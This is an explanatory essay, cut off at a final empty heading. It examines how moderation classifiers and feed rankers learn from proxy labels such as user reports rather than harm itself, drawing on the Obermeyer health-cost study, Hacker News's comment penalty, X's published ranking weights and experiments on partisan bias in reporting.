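# When content moderation systems learn to suppress conflict instead of harm

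## What is a moderation system trained to predict, and how does that differ from harm?

Content moderation means deciding what people may post on an online platform and how widely each post spreads. Platforms publish rules and employ reviewers to apply them, but software does most of this work because there are too many posts for people to review. According to Meta's 2023 page *How technology detects violations*, people post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, has a little over 15,000 reviewers, so even one billion items would come to roughly 65,000 per reviewer per day.

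Content moderation is meant to reduce harm. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) states that nobody deploys a moderation system to reproduce the habits of the people who labelled its training data. But harm mostly happens where no platform can record it. If a woman reads a threat, sleeps badly for a month and closes her account, the platform records at most the account closure.

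A typical machine learning model needs a recorded answer, called a label, for every example it learns from. Log files don't record harm, so engineers use something they do record, such as a user's complaint, a reviewer's verdict or a paid reader's rating. This stand-in is called a proxy target. The model's scores predict the proxy, even if the company hopes they track harm.

### From a written rule to a removed post

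A comment under a news story about a planning dispute might read, "People like you should be driven out of this town." The comment is rude if it is aimed at a property developer, but if it is aimed at a Muslim family that wants to open a prayer room, it is a call to expel people for their religion, the kind of speech hate speech rules exist to stop.

Moderation starts with a policy. A useful policy contains a harm definition, which states what content is prohibited or damaging precisely enough for two reviewers to apply it to the same post. Reviewers apply the policy to earlier posts, and their decisions become labels. Engineers then train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, by adjusting it until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Given a new comment, the classifier returns a score, say 0.82, which is roughly the estimated chance that a reviewer would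 call the comment hate speech.

Meta (2022) described using one model to make the prediction and a separate enforcement system to determine whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people, or lower in a feed) or send it to a human reviewer. The second step depends on thresholds for the predicted score. For example, with invented figures, a platform might delete everything above 0.95, send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) already described a similar approach, with automated decisions reserved for areas where content was "highly likely to be violating".

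Companies choose which mistakes to tolerate when they set the threshold, and they revise that choice. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in January 2025 Meta decided to require "a much higher degree of confidence" before a takedown, and to act on less severe violations only after a user had reported them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called this a trade-off in which the company would catch less bad material but take down fewer innocent people's posts, in remarks reprinted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*.

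With a score of 0.82, the comment goes into the queue for human review. Meta orders that queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A reviewer opens the thread, works out who "people like you" are, and decides whether the comment breaks a rule. That decision, like every reviewer's decision, goes into the training data. A post that scores low and draws no complaint seldom reaches a reviewer, so it seldom becomes a new example for the next version of the model.

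A comment may lose readers before anyone has confirmed that it violates a rule. Under Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards*, the company demotes posts on a prediction alone and removes them if the violation is confirmed. The size of the demotion can vary with the system's confidence and the poster's past violations, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*.

Moderation software is changing quickly, but the standard used to judge it has changed less. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a phased move to more advanced models, covering languages spoken by 98% of people online. Before a new system makes real decisions, Meta compares its output with the decisions of its most experienced reviewers, so human decisions under a written policy still define the right answer.

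### Classifiers and feed rankers

A moderation classifier predicts whether a post belongs to a prohibited category, and the prediction is normally the same whoever is reading. A feed-ranking model predicts how high a post should appear in a particular person's feed, so its output depends on the reader as well as the post.

According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model first selects about 500 posts for a user, and the system applies "integrity processes" that reduce the spread of problematic ones. Other models predict what the user will find relevant and valuable. The system then combines the predictions into a relevance score and sorts the posts by it. The predictions used for the final order include whether a post is problematic and should get less distribution. Each platform combines its predictions with its own formula.

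Either model can suppress speech. Deletion removes a post's entire audience, and a low rank can come close, because someone who scrolls past thirty posts never sees the one ranked 400th. People usually notice when their post is deleted and can often appeal, but if it is ranked low, they see only a small number of views and can't easily tell whether the post was demoted or just dull.

The boundary between the two is not always clear. Under a former guideline, Facebook demoted comments that Meta predicted people were likely to hide or report. Meta deleted the guideline in July 2025, explaining in its *Content Distribution Guidelines* that it now takes a "personalized ranking approach" to such comments. It seems to have moved the prediction from a rule for everyone into each reader's own ranking.

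### Harm as something nobody can measure directly

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought to computing the vocabulary that social scientists have long used for unobservable quantities. A construct is an abstraction that people care about but cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers operationalize a construct by choosing observable things that should reflect it, and a measurement model specifies the assumed link between the two. The simplest link is direct substitution, as when a researcher treats income as socioeconomic status and ignores wealth, education and occupation.

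Even height, which anyone can observe, needs assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach write each reading as

measured height = true height + error

Averaging many measurements gets closer to the truth when the errors are mostly random, as they are with a ruler. It doesn't correct the heights people state on dating websites, because both sexes exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more. A million profiles would reproduce that pattern very precisely. Similarly, collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but doesn't remove a bias that the labellers share.

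In moderation, the construct is harm or something close to it, and the label is the measurement. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) names "language toxicity" and "community health" as constructs of this type, and treats proxies as a special case of measurement models. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues make the same distinction between construct and measurement for tests of language models in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*. They define harm as the real-world effect on people that a metric is meant to approximate, and warn that designers can unintentionally drift from the harm they defined to the one they measure.

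Jacobs and Wallach describe two kinds of checks that could reveal this drift. Reliability checks test whether similar inputs give similar outputs at different times. Validity checks test how well the measurement captures the construct, which is a matter of degree. Two of their validity checks apply directly to moderation. A test of discriminant validity would check whether a hate speech score also varies with things that should be irrelevant, such as the topic of a post. A test of predictive validity would check whether high scores are associated with consequences that weren't used in training, such as the targets of a comment leaving the site.

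Machine learning engineers usually test a model by holding back part of the labelled data and seeing how often the model gives the recorded answer. This shows how well the model predicts the label, but not whether the label measures what it is meant to measure. Comparing one model with another can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point to COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending and counts a new arrest as a new offence. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, but this wouldn't show how well any of them predict reoffending, because some crimes never lead to an arrest and some people are arrested without having committed a crime.

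### A worked case: predicting cost in place of illness

The best-documented example of a label that differs from a system's purpose comes from American medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that health systems use to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the label it was trained to predict was each patient's total medical spending. It did not use race as an input.

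The researchers used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital to compare patients' risk scores with their later spending and illness. The scores predicted spending well. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The scores predicted illness less well. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically identified patients for its care program, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

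Cost differed from need because equally ill patients did not receive equal care. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including barriers that come with poverty and a weaker relationship with doctors. An accurate forecast of cost would therefore understate Black patients' need.

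To gauge the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models that differed only in their label. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

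The three models looked similar by ordinary standards of accuracy. The top group accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the cost label and 12.1% under the illness label, a real difference but a small one compared with the near doubling in Black patients' share of that group. A buyer comparing accuracy figures would have had little warning of the disparity. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

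Obermeyer's team could expose the gap because they had patients' diagnoses and laboratory results as well as their bills. Platforms rarely have comparably good records of how posts affected people, so a similar gap is harder to expose in moderation.

### What a label can record

Platforms have four main sources of labels, and often mix them.

The cheapest training signal is the report, or flag, a user's notice that a post may break the rules. It records that one person objected at one moment. Users send reports unprompted and unpaid, sometimes within minutes of a post going up, and in whatever languages they speak. They also block, mute and tap "not interested" without being asked or paid. Platforms call all of these signals, including reports, negative feedback.

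Past removals record that the platform acted before. Enforcement produces these records as a by-product, at no extra cost. The simplest way to use them involves hardly any learning. Software compares a new post with ones already taken down, then removes a near-copy or passes it to a reviewer. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), calls this technique similarity learning.

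A company can also pay people to read comments and give their impressions. Google's Perspective service, for example, scores comments for toxicity, which roughly means rudeness likely to make someone leave a discussion. Each label records the impression of a reader who usually isn't part of the conversation. This method appeals to companies because they can choose which comments to label, get an answer for each one, and don't have to teach anyone a long rulebook.

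Expert decisions under a rule record whether a trained reviewer thinks a post meets a written definition, and they are slow and expensive to collect. Meta uses decisions like these to audit itself. Meta's *Precision* describes staff labeling samples of posts on which the company has acted, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. Because reviewers judge posts against the policy, even a flawless reviewer won't flag a kind of harm that the policy leaves out.

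### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a post that the system acts on even though it does not meet the definition of harm. A false negative is a post that meets the definition but is left alone. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful posts that the system flags.

Suppose a forum has 10,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful, and its moderators try the same classifier at two thresholds.

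| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Harmful comments among them | 75 | 54 |
| False positives | 75 | 6 |
| False negatives | 25 | 46 |
| Precision | 50% | 90% |
| Recall | 75% | 54% |

With the higher threshold, the software flags 69 fewer harmless comments but misses 21 more harmful ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because software that flagged nothing would classify 9,900 of 10,000 comments correctly. Every figure in the table also depends on who decided which 100 comments were harmful. If the forum had counted reported comments instead, the same flags would have produced a different precision.

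Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake by Meta's own rules. Meta's earlier *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a milder-sounding figure, reporting that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced that quarter. Both figures can be right because most posts never attract any enforcement. But people produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of even one hundred billion is a hundred million.

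Recall is harder to estimate because someone has to search for harmful posts among those nobody flagged. Meta publishes prevalence, an estimate from labelled samples of how common violating content is. Changes in labelling can change that estimate. Late in 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to new training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples.

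## Which signs of conflict do platforms build into their rankings?

A conflict signal is any measure of objection or argument. Examples include negative feedback, such as reports and mutes, and threads where people argue under a post without voting for it. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* lists predicted hides and reports among the inputs that can demote a comment. Few platforms publish their ranking formulas. Hacker News and X have each published much of theirs, and they treat conflict differently.

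### Hacker News: comments against votes

Y Combinator, a company that invests in startups, runs Hacker News, a site where members submit links, upvote the ones they like and comment on them. The thirty highest-ranked stories fill the front page. Source code for a version of the site is public, and the programmer Ken Shirriff wanted to know whether the live site followed it. For several days in November 2013, as Shirriff (2013) explains in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, he downloaded the top 60 stories every minute, worked out the score each should have had, and looked for stories in the wrong place. The formula was

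score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Votes raise a story and age lowers it. Age has the larger exponent, so every story sinks in the end.

Most stories ranked where the formula predicted. The rest consistently ranked lower, which suggested a penalty, a factor below 1 that multiplies the whole score. About 20% of front-page stories and 38% of second-page stories had one. Some penalties depended on the title or the website. Any headline containing "NSA" (the American surveillance agency, then constantly in the news) seemed to get a factor of 0.4, though the site later dropped that penalty.

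Another penalty applied to stories with more comments than votes. In the published code, it starts when such a story has more than 20 comments, and it multiplies the score by (votes/comments)^2. On the live site, Shirriff saw it start at 40 comments. He suspected that the exponent there was 3 but hadn't proved it.

For a story with 60 votes and 80 comments, the factor is (60/80)^2, or 0.56. With an exponent of 3, it would be 0.42. If the story is three hours old, its score drops from about 1.44 to 0.81, or to 0.61 with an exponent of 3. The story then ranks level with an unpenalized story of the same age that has about 30 votes, or 21 with an exponent of 3. The percentage loss is larger in votes than in score because the formula raises votes to the power 0.8.

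The penalty also applies all at once. Under the threshold Shirriff observed, a story with 30 votes and 39 comments keeps its full score, and the next comment cuts it by 44% (58% with an exponent of 3). Shirriff saw an article about Chromebook laptops fall from 5th place to 22nd the moment it reached 40 comments. He also saw a post introducing a service for getting health records from any doctor drop from 17th place to outside the top 60 when it reached 40 comments.

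The ratio is based on the idea that people who like a story vote for it, while people who come to fight just comment. That is a plausible rule of thumb, but the formula doesn't account for what the comments say, so forty technical questions about health records count the same as forty insults. Someone who comments often and rarely votes also pushes every story they discuss a little closer to the penalty, including the ones they enjoyed.

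Moderators correct some of these mistakes by hand. In a later thread, a longtime Hacker News moderator with the username dang explained that a story had set off the site's "flamewar detector". Moderators review the submissions it affects and remove the penalty if the thread isn't a flamewar, as dang had done in that case. This review probably helps with cases like the health records service if it happens while the story is still fresh. But moderators are checking whether people are fighting, so an important story with an ugly thread would keep its penalty.

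### Garrett's count and the moderators' reply

If the penalty depends on quarrels, it should fall more heavily on topics that people quarrel about. In October 2014 the programmer Matthew Garrett tried to measure this. He collected just over two months of hourly snapshots showing each story's age, score and position, looked for stories that ranked lower than they should have, and sorted them by words in the title. Of the 17 stories with "women" in the title, 13 had a penalty. Garrett concluded that the ranking tends to penalize stories about social issues, though he said the analysis wasn't especially rigorous.

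A member submitted his post to Hacker News, and in edwintorok's thread, *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)* (2014), one commenter went back through the data. The results depended heavily on the choice of word:

| Word in title | Penalized | Not penalized |
|---|---|---|
| women | 13 | 4 |
| woman | 2 | 7 |
| girls | 0 | 3 |
| female | 5 | 1 |

Garrett's list included "women" and "female" but left out the other two. Two of the five penalized "female" stories were about animals, one of them about mice. Across all four rows, 20 stories were penalized and 15 were not, so the majority were still penalized, although a title with two of the words would count twice. It's hard to know what to compare that majority with. Garrett compared these words with ones like "ARM" and "Intel", so even a solid difference might only have shown that news about computer chips does better than everything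 else. With only a handful of titles per word, the count is little more than a reason to look further.

The moderator dang replied in the same thread that the ranking "doesn't consider social issues at all", apart from temporary penalties on subjects that were flooding the site, such as the NSA earlier and probably Ebola at the time. dang said Garrett was mostly seeing the effects of user flags and of the voting-ring detector, software that looks for groups of accounts promoting a story together. According to dang, the same thing happened to threads about basic income, high-frequency trading and even competing approaches to data types in programming languages.

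Garrett replied that if stories about social issues set off these mechanisms more often than the average story, then the ranking system is biased against them. People spent the next dozen comments arguing about the word "algorithm", which dang used to mean the code and Garrett used to mean everything that decides where a story ends up, including the people who flag it. The two mostly agreed on the facts, since dang, the moderator, had already said that hot political controversies reliably attract many flags as well as many upvotes. I think Garrett has the stronger argument about outcomes, because a program's results can be skewed by a trait that it doesn't use as an input. The hospital program that predicted spending, for example, produced racially skewed results without using race.

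The people who flagged these stories weren't necessarily hostile to them. One commenter, who guessed that he shared Garrett's views on diversity, said he reliably flagged diversity stories that he thought were likely to start a fight. He admitted to joining in those fights too.

The penalty also does not ban topics. On the day of the dispute, an opinion piece by Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, which another commenter counted as a diversity story, was at the top of the site all day with more than 2,000 upvotes. The controversy penalty only applies when comments outnumber votes, so it can affect a story that divides readers but not one with enough upvotes, however long the thread gets.

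The moderator, dang, defended this as a way to keep the site healthy. Angry threads drive away thoughtful members and attract people who like angry threads, and the effect compounds. The ratio of comments to votes is a reasonable measure for that purpose because it detects something close to what the moderators want to reduce. It would be a much worse measure of whether a story harms anyone, and dang never proposed using it that way.

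### X: a price on each predicted reaction

Hacker News counts comments and votes that people have already made. X, formerly Twitter, ranks its "For You" feed by predicting what each viewer will do next. The company released parts of its code in 2023 and in January and May 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the January release named the predicted actions but did not give the value of each. The values were still missing in May. X added them on 13 August 2026. That day it also began testing a tool that lets people check whether the platform has limited the reach of their posts (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool*).

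When someone opens the feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A model called Phoenix then estimates, for each post, the probability that this particular viewer will like it, reply to it, report it, and so on through a long list of actions. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the August weights, including these:

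| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quoting the post | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Suppose Phoenix predicts a 0.1% chance that a viewer will report a post. That lowers the post's score by 0.001 × 234, or 0.234 points. To offset this with likes, the predicted chance of a like would have to rise by 46.8 percentage points (0.468 × 0.5 = 0.234).

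The formula multiplies each weight by the probability of that action and doesn't use the number of reports a post has received. After the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this. According to the comment, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the total if its weight were small. If that figure is right, a 0.1% chance of a report is far above normal, and the average report term subtracts less than half of what the average like term adds (234 ÷ 1,000 is 0.234, against 0.5).

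The invented example below applies the weights to a photo of a bridge and an argument about rent control, both ranked for the same viewer. It uses only four of the actions.

| | Bridge photo | Rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 8% → +0.040 | 6% → +0.030 |
| Reply | 0.5% → +0.025 | 4% → +0.200 |
| "Not interested" | 0.05% → −0.022 | 0.2% → −0.086 |
| Report | 0.001% → −0.002 | 0.02% → −0.047 |
| Score | 0.041 | 0.097 |

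The viewer is less likely to enjoy the argument than the photo, four times as likely to tap "not interested" on it and twenty times as likely to report it. The argument still scores much higher than the photo because of the replies. It would stay ahead until the predicted chance of a report reached about 0.044%. At 0.1%, its score would be −0.090.

Posts with negative totals can still appear. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, explains that the system compresses their scores into a tiny range above zero, below every post whose total isn't negative. The system then adjusts scores further. For instance, posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep only 75% of their score, and each successive post by the same author loses more of its score.

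### Reports by other people

If the formula ignores the number of reports, a crowd can't push a post down simply by reporting it many times. Antipov explains that X also counts a negative reaction only if the person reacting got the post through the home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat, opens the post directly and reports it shouldn't have the same effect.

Reports still affect the ranking, because Phoenix has to learn from past behaviour who reports what. According to X's comment, a reaction mainly affects recommendations for people who behave similarly. Social Media Today gave marketers a narrower account, in which the penalties apply only to one viewer. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still influence training, moderation or other systems outside the formula.

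There is a good case for giving rejection a heavy weight. The Knight Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the large penalty in the 2023 formula because it lets people improve their own feeds by teaching the system what they don't want. Somebody who mutes three accounts that post about football presumably wants less football. The case is weaker when the penalty also affects people who merely resemble the person who objected, because they may see less of a subject they never complained about and have no way of noticing.

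A predicted report is also a prediction about the viewer's behaviour, and it has the same weight whether the viewer would be reporting a death threat or an opinion they can't stand. The effect of this term therefore depends heavily on who files reports and about what.

### Paying for replies, charging for reports

On Hacker News, a rush of comments can lower a story's rank. X's formula raises posts that are likely to get replies, adding 5 points per unit of probability whether the reply is "congratulations" or "you idiot". It treats quotes the same way, although people often quote a post to mock it. The formula therefore raises a post for conflict that keeps people talking, but lowers it for conflict that makes them want the post or its author gone.

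The Stanford study behind Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, using a standard list of 19, and compared each person's "For You" feed with the feed of accounts they had chosen to follow. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" when they clashed with a user's values than when they matched them. Users were also more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. These findings are consistent with a system that counts an angry reply as interest, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the reply weight from the rest of the ranking.

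X seems to know that replies are ambiguous. In July 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a boost for people who follow each other, saying the reply section had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Ammon News, *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground*, 2026). In the August code, an original post by a mutual follower gets a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. The formula can't measure the tone of a future reply, so it uses the relationship between the two people as a rough substitute.

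X made more adjustments in the autumn. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's post-by-post reading of the code from early December 2026, X now labels posts that fish for replies, and the label is meant to cancel the points for predicted replies. Mick thinks this is already live but couldn't confirm it, because the last switch isn't in the public code. X has also built a 70% cut, named "negativity" in the code, for posts by strangers whose reposts exceed 7% of their likes or whose links attract unusually many clicks. In early December the cut was switched off. Its repost test looks a lot like the Hacker News ratio, with reposts in place of comments and likes in place of upvotes.

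### Weights that keep moving

Twitter's ranking weights can change. In the 2023 release, a like was worth 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the author then engaged with 75, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* by ernests. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −369 for a report and −74 for other negative feedback. The weights were applied to the predicted probability of each action, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

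A report therefore weighed 27 times as much as a reply in 2023 and 47 times as much in August 2026. Over the same period, its weight fell from 738 to 468 times that of a like. These ratios are only a rough guide, since a new model may predict reports more or less often than the old one did.

Between August and early December, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps, while the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Measured in likes, the penalty for "not interested" therefore fell slightly, from 86.4 to 78.7, although Mick presents it as rising. The report weight was still −234, so a 0.1% chance of a report now offsets about 33 percentage points of predicted likes, down from 46.8 in August.

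### What remains undisclosed

The public weights show how much a predicted report lowers a post's score, but not which posts get a high prediction. That depends on the trained Phoenix model, and *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August repository, lists the live model's learned numbers among the things X held back. X did publish the training code, with synthetic data for experiments, but a model trained on that data can't show whether the live one predicts more reports for posts about abortion than for posts about gardening. To find out, an outsider would need the live model's predictions for a large sample of real posts.

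X also runs a separate filter that labels posts for spam, abuse, hateful conduct, violent speech and other categories. Some of these labels are much closer to a definition of harm than a predicted mute is. A label can keep a post out of strangers' recommendations while the author's followers still see it. *What's missing* notes that X withheld the prompts for its AI classifiers and some of the rule files, and replaced several severity cut-offs with the placeholder 9.99. Without the missing information, outsiders can't work out how abusive a post has to be before the filter acts.

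Some commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* doubted whether the published code is the code X runs, and pointed out that outsiders can't check it against the live site. X's new transparency tool helps only a little. It gives eligible users monthly totals of the labels on their accounts and posts, but a low score from predicted reports isn't a label, so the totals don't include it.

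Hacker News also keeps some details of its ranking secret, so Shirriff had to infer the threshold used on the live site from stories that dropped in the rankings. His estimate is now thirteen years old. The moderators say they will explain almost anything except the voting-ring detector, because people who want to cheat would use the details. That detector pushed Shirriff's article about penalties off the front page within minutes, and he later heard that it had been triggered by mistake.

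## Who reports posts, and what do they report?

X's formula subtracts more for a predicted report than for a predicted block or mute, and since January 2025 Meta has waited for a report before acting on less severe violations. Both companies therefore depend on who reports posts and what they object to. Platforms publish little about either, so most of the evidence comes from experiments and surveys.

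### Abuse, criticism and the reader's own side

For *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, Enock, Margetts and Bright (2026) ran five experiments with American adults. They preregistered all five, filing their plans before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 316 people (161 Democrats and 155 Republicans) read part of a news story about the coming presidential election and then scrolled through mock comments beneath it. Twenty-four of the comments were abusive, such as a call to hang all supporters of a party. Another 24 were mildly critical, such as a complaint that a party focuses on the wrong issues. Half the participants saw comments about Democrats, and the rest saw the same comments about Republicans. The researchers asked participants to click a flag icon on any offensive comment they would normally want to report.

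Participants flagged 47.1% of the abusive comments and 1.3% of the critical ones. They flagged 50.5% of the abuse aimed at their own party and 43.8% of the abuse aimed at the other. Their reports were therefore biased towards their own side, but this gap of about 7 percentage points was much smaller than the gap of about 46 points between abusive and critical comments.

All of the bias in that experiment came from Republicans. Democrats flagged abuse of the two parties at nearly the same rate, so the gap among Republicans must have been around 13 points to produce the average gap. Republicans also flagged 3.7% of the criticism of their own party and 0.3% of the criticism of Democrats.

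The other four experiments used nearly the same design with different topics. The two on abortion used misogynistic abuse aimed at women who support abortion rights or women who oppose them. In the table, "own" and "other" mean the participant's own side and the opposing side. The criticism figures for politics are averages of the two parties' rates.

| Subject | Abuse, own | Abuse, other | Criticism, own | Criticism, other |
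|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 50.5% | 43.8% | about 2% | about 0.6% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion, one side attacked | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Abortion, both sides attacked | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Outside party politics, people on both sides of each issue showed some bias. In the last experiment, where participants saw attacks on both groups in one feed, the gap in reporting abuse shrank from 11.7 points to 3.8. Supporters of abortion rights favoured their own side only when they reported abuse, and opponents only when they reported criticism. Enock and colleagues suggest that seeing both groups attacked reminds people that the other side suffers abuse too. If so, people whose feeds mostly show attacks on their own side would probably be more biased in what they report.

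In the abstract, the bias is 17% to 63%, but it is smaller when calculated from the raw rates for abuse, at 7% to 22%. The bias is proportionally far larger for criticism. In the climate experiment, people flagged criticism of their own side about nine times as often as criticism of the other side. They rarely flagged either, but an ordinary argument contains much more criticism than abuse.

Suppose a thread about climate activists has 980 critical comments and 20 abusive ones, and readers flag them at the rates in the climate experiment. A supporter of the activists who read the whole thread would report about 11 abusive comments and 45 critical ones, while an opponent who read it all would report about 10 abusive comments and 5 critical ones. Only one in five of the supporter's reports would concern abuse, compared with two in three of the opponent's. The supporter would also send almost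 four times as many reports, and a model trained on these reports could learn to treat criticism of the activists as a violation.

Real readers report much less than this. In a British survey the researchers cite, only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful thing they saw, whereas the experiment's participants had been told to look for offensive comments. The researchers also made the choice fairly easy by contrasting death threats and slurs with complaints about policy. Moderators spend much of their effort on comments that fall in between.

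On Yahoo Answers, where members answered each other's questions, human inspectors checked users' reports. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that people who filed more reports also had more of them upheld, and concluded that a reported post very likely broke the rules. This correlation only weakly supports the conclusion, because it would be just as high if inspectors rejected a third of everyone's reports.

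### The people who report

REspect! is a German organization that takes reports of posts that may be illegal. It was the first in Germany to become a "trusted flagger", a body whose reports get priority under the European Union's Digital Services Act. From May 2024 to July 2025, its automatic reply to each report included a link to a survey. *Bystanders and Reporters* (Quint, Theocharis and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from 699 verified reporters with a survey of 1,353 adults meant to resemble the German population.

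The reporters were slightly older than the national average (47 against 45). They were also more educated (45% had at least a bachelor's degree), and more of them were men than women. The political differences were much bigger. Half had attended a protest and 84% had signed a petition. Their politics clustered at the left end of the scale, while the public's centred on the middle. Reporters also put more weight on protection from harm, relative to free speech, than the public did.

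When asked why they report content, 35% of them chose civic duty and 19% chose advocacy for a cause. The largest share (39%) had reported posts about groups they didn't belong to, while only 18% had reported attacks on themselves. This is compatible with the bias that Enock and colleagues found, because people can take a group's side without belonging to it. For example, a left-leaning German who reports attacks on refugees may be less likely to notice attacks on conservatives.

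The sample has serious limits. Only 5% to 11% of those invited each month took part, and they were probably the most motivated. About 5% of Germans report posts through outside organizations, while 34% have reported something to a platform. Many of the 699 turned to REspect! because they thought platforms ignored reports, so they may differ from someone who casually reports a post to a platform. The comparison survey had too few highly educated people, which exaggerates the education gap. The two surveys also labelled the ends of the political scale differently.

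Despite those limits, the survey shows how a set of reports can be more politically lopsided than the group of people who sent it, which would also matter inside a platform. A small number of frequent reporters sent a disproportionate share of the reports, and their politics were more uniform than those of the whole sample.

### The poster's identity and the reader's politics

People might also report a post because of who wrote it. Feezell, Conroy and colleagues (2023), in *Who Gets Flagged?*, showed 2,500 members of an American survey panel four short mock feeds. Each feed contained two harmless posts and one inflammatory post, which the researchers wrote to stay within the big platforms' rules. They randomly varied the name and photo on the inflammatory post, so its author appeared to be a Black man, a Black woman, a White man, a White woman or no one identifiable.

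In the American experiment, the apparent author made no significant difference to how often people reported a post, and neither did sharing the author's race or gender. The experiment used four posts and a set of stock photos, so it can't rule out a small effect. Big Think described a German survey in which people were far more likely to flag hateful posts by women than posts by men when the posts attacked women or sexual minorities. The two results may not conflict, because the American experiment didn't test hostility towards women or sexual minorities. Its posts attacked a politician, terrorists, the police and the left-wing movement Antifa.

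Democrats were more likely than Republicans to report each of the four posts, including one that called every police officer racist. Party loyalty doesn't easily explain that pattern, so Democrats may have a lower threshold for reporting.

In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) tried to separate party loyalty from differences in how willing people are to remove false content. They showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false headlines each, one that suited the reader's party and one that suited the other, and told them that fact-checkers had found both false. Readers might disagree about removal because they still disagreed about the facts, because they wanted to protect falsehoods that helped their party, or because they disagreed about whether false content should be removed at all.

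On average, Democrats would report a false headline as harmful 49% of the time and Republicans 27%. Democrats wanted the platform to remove it 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. The gap between the parties remained among people who agreed that the headline was inaccurate. Democrats were 13 points less likely to report a headline if it suited their own party, while Republicans were equally likely to report it whether or not it suited theirs.

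Only Republicans favoured their own side in the experiment on abuse of the two parties, while only Democrats did in the study of false headlines. Neither study shows that one party reports honestly and the other doesn't. The difference in how willing they are to report at all seems a bigger problem for anyone counting reports. If Democrats report nearly twice as readily, a false headline that circulates among them will attract more reports than an equally false one among Republicans.

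This pattern extends beyond the United States. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026), people in ten countries saw a hateful post modelled on an example from X's guidelines. Their ideology and views on free speech predicted what they wanted done about it.

Political bias can also distort reports of misinformation. In *Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging* (2020), Coscia and Rossi simulated a network where people don't flag news sources that share their politics, and the most neutral and accurate sources ended up with the most flags. A simulation can't establish how often this happens, but Enock and colleagues cite the paper alongside their own results as evidence that political bias is common in such reports.

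### Organized reporting

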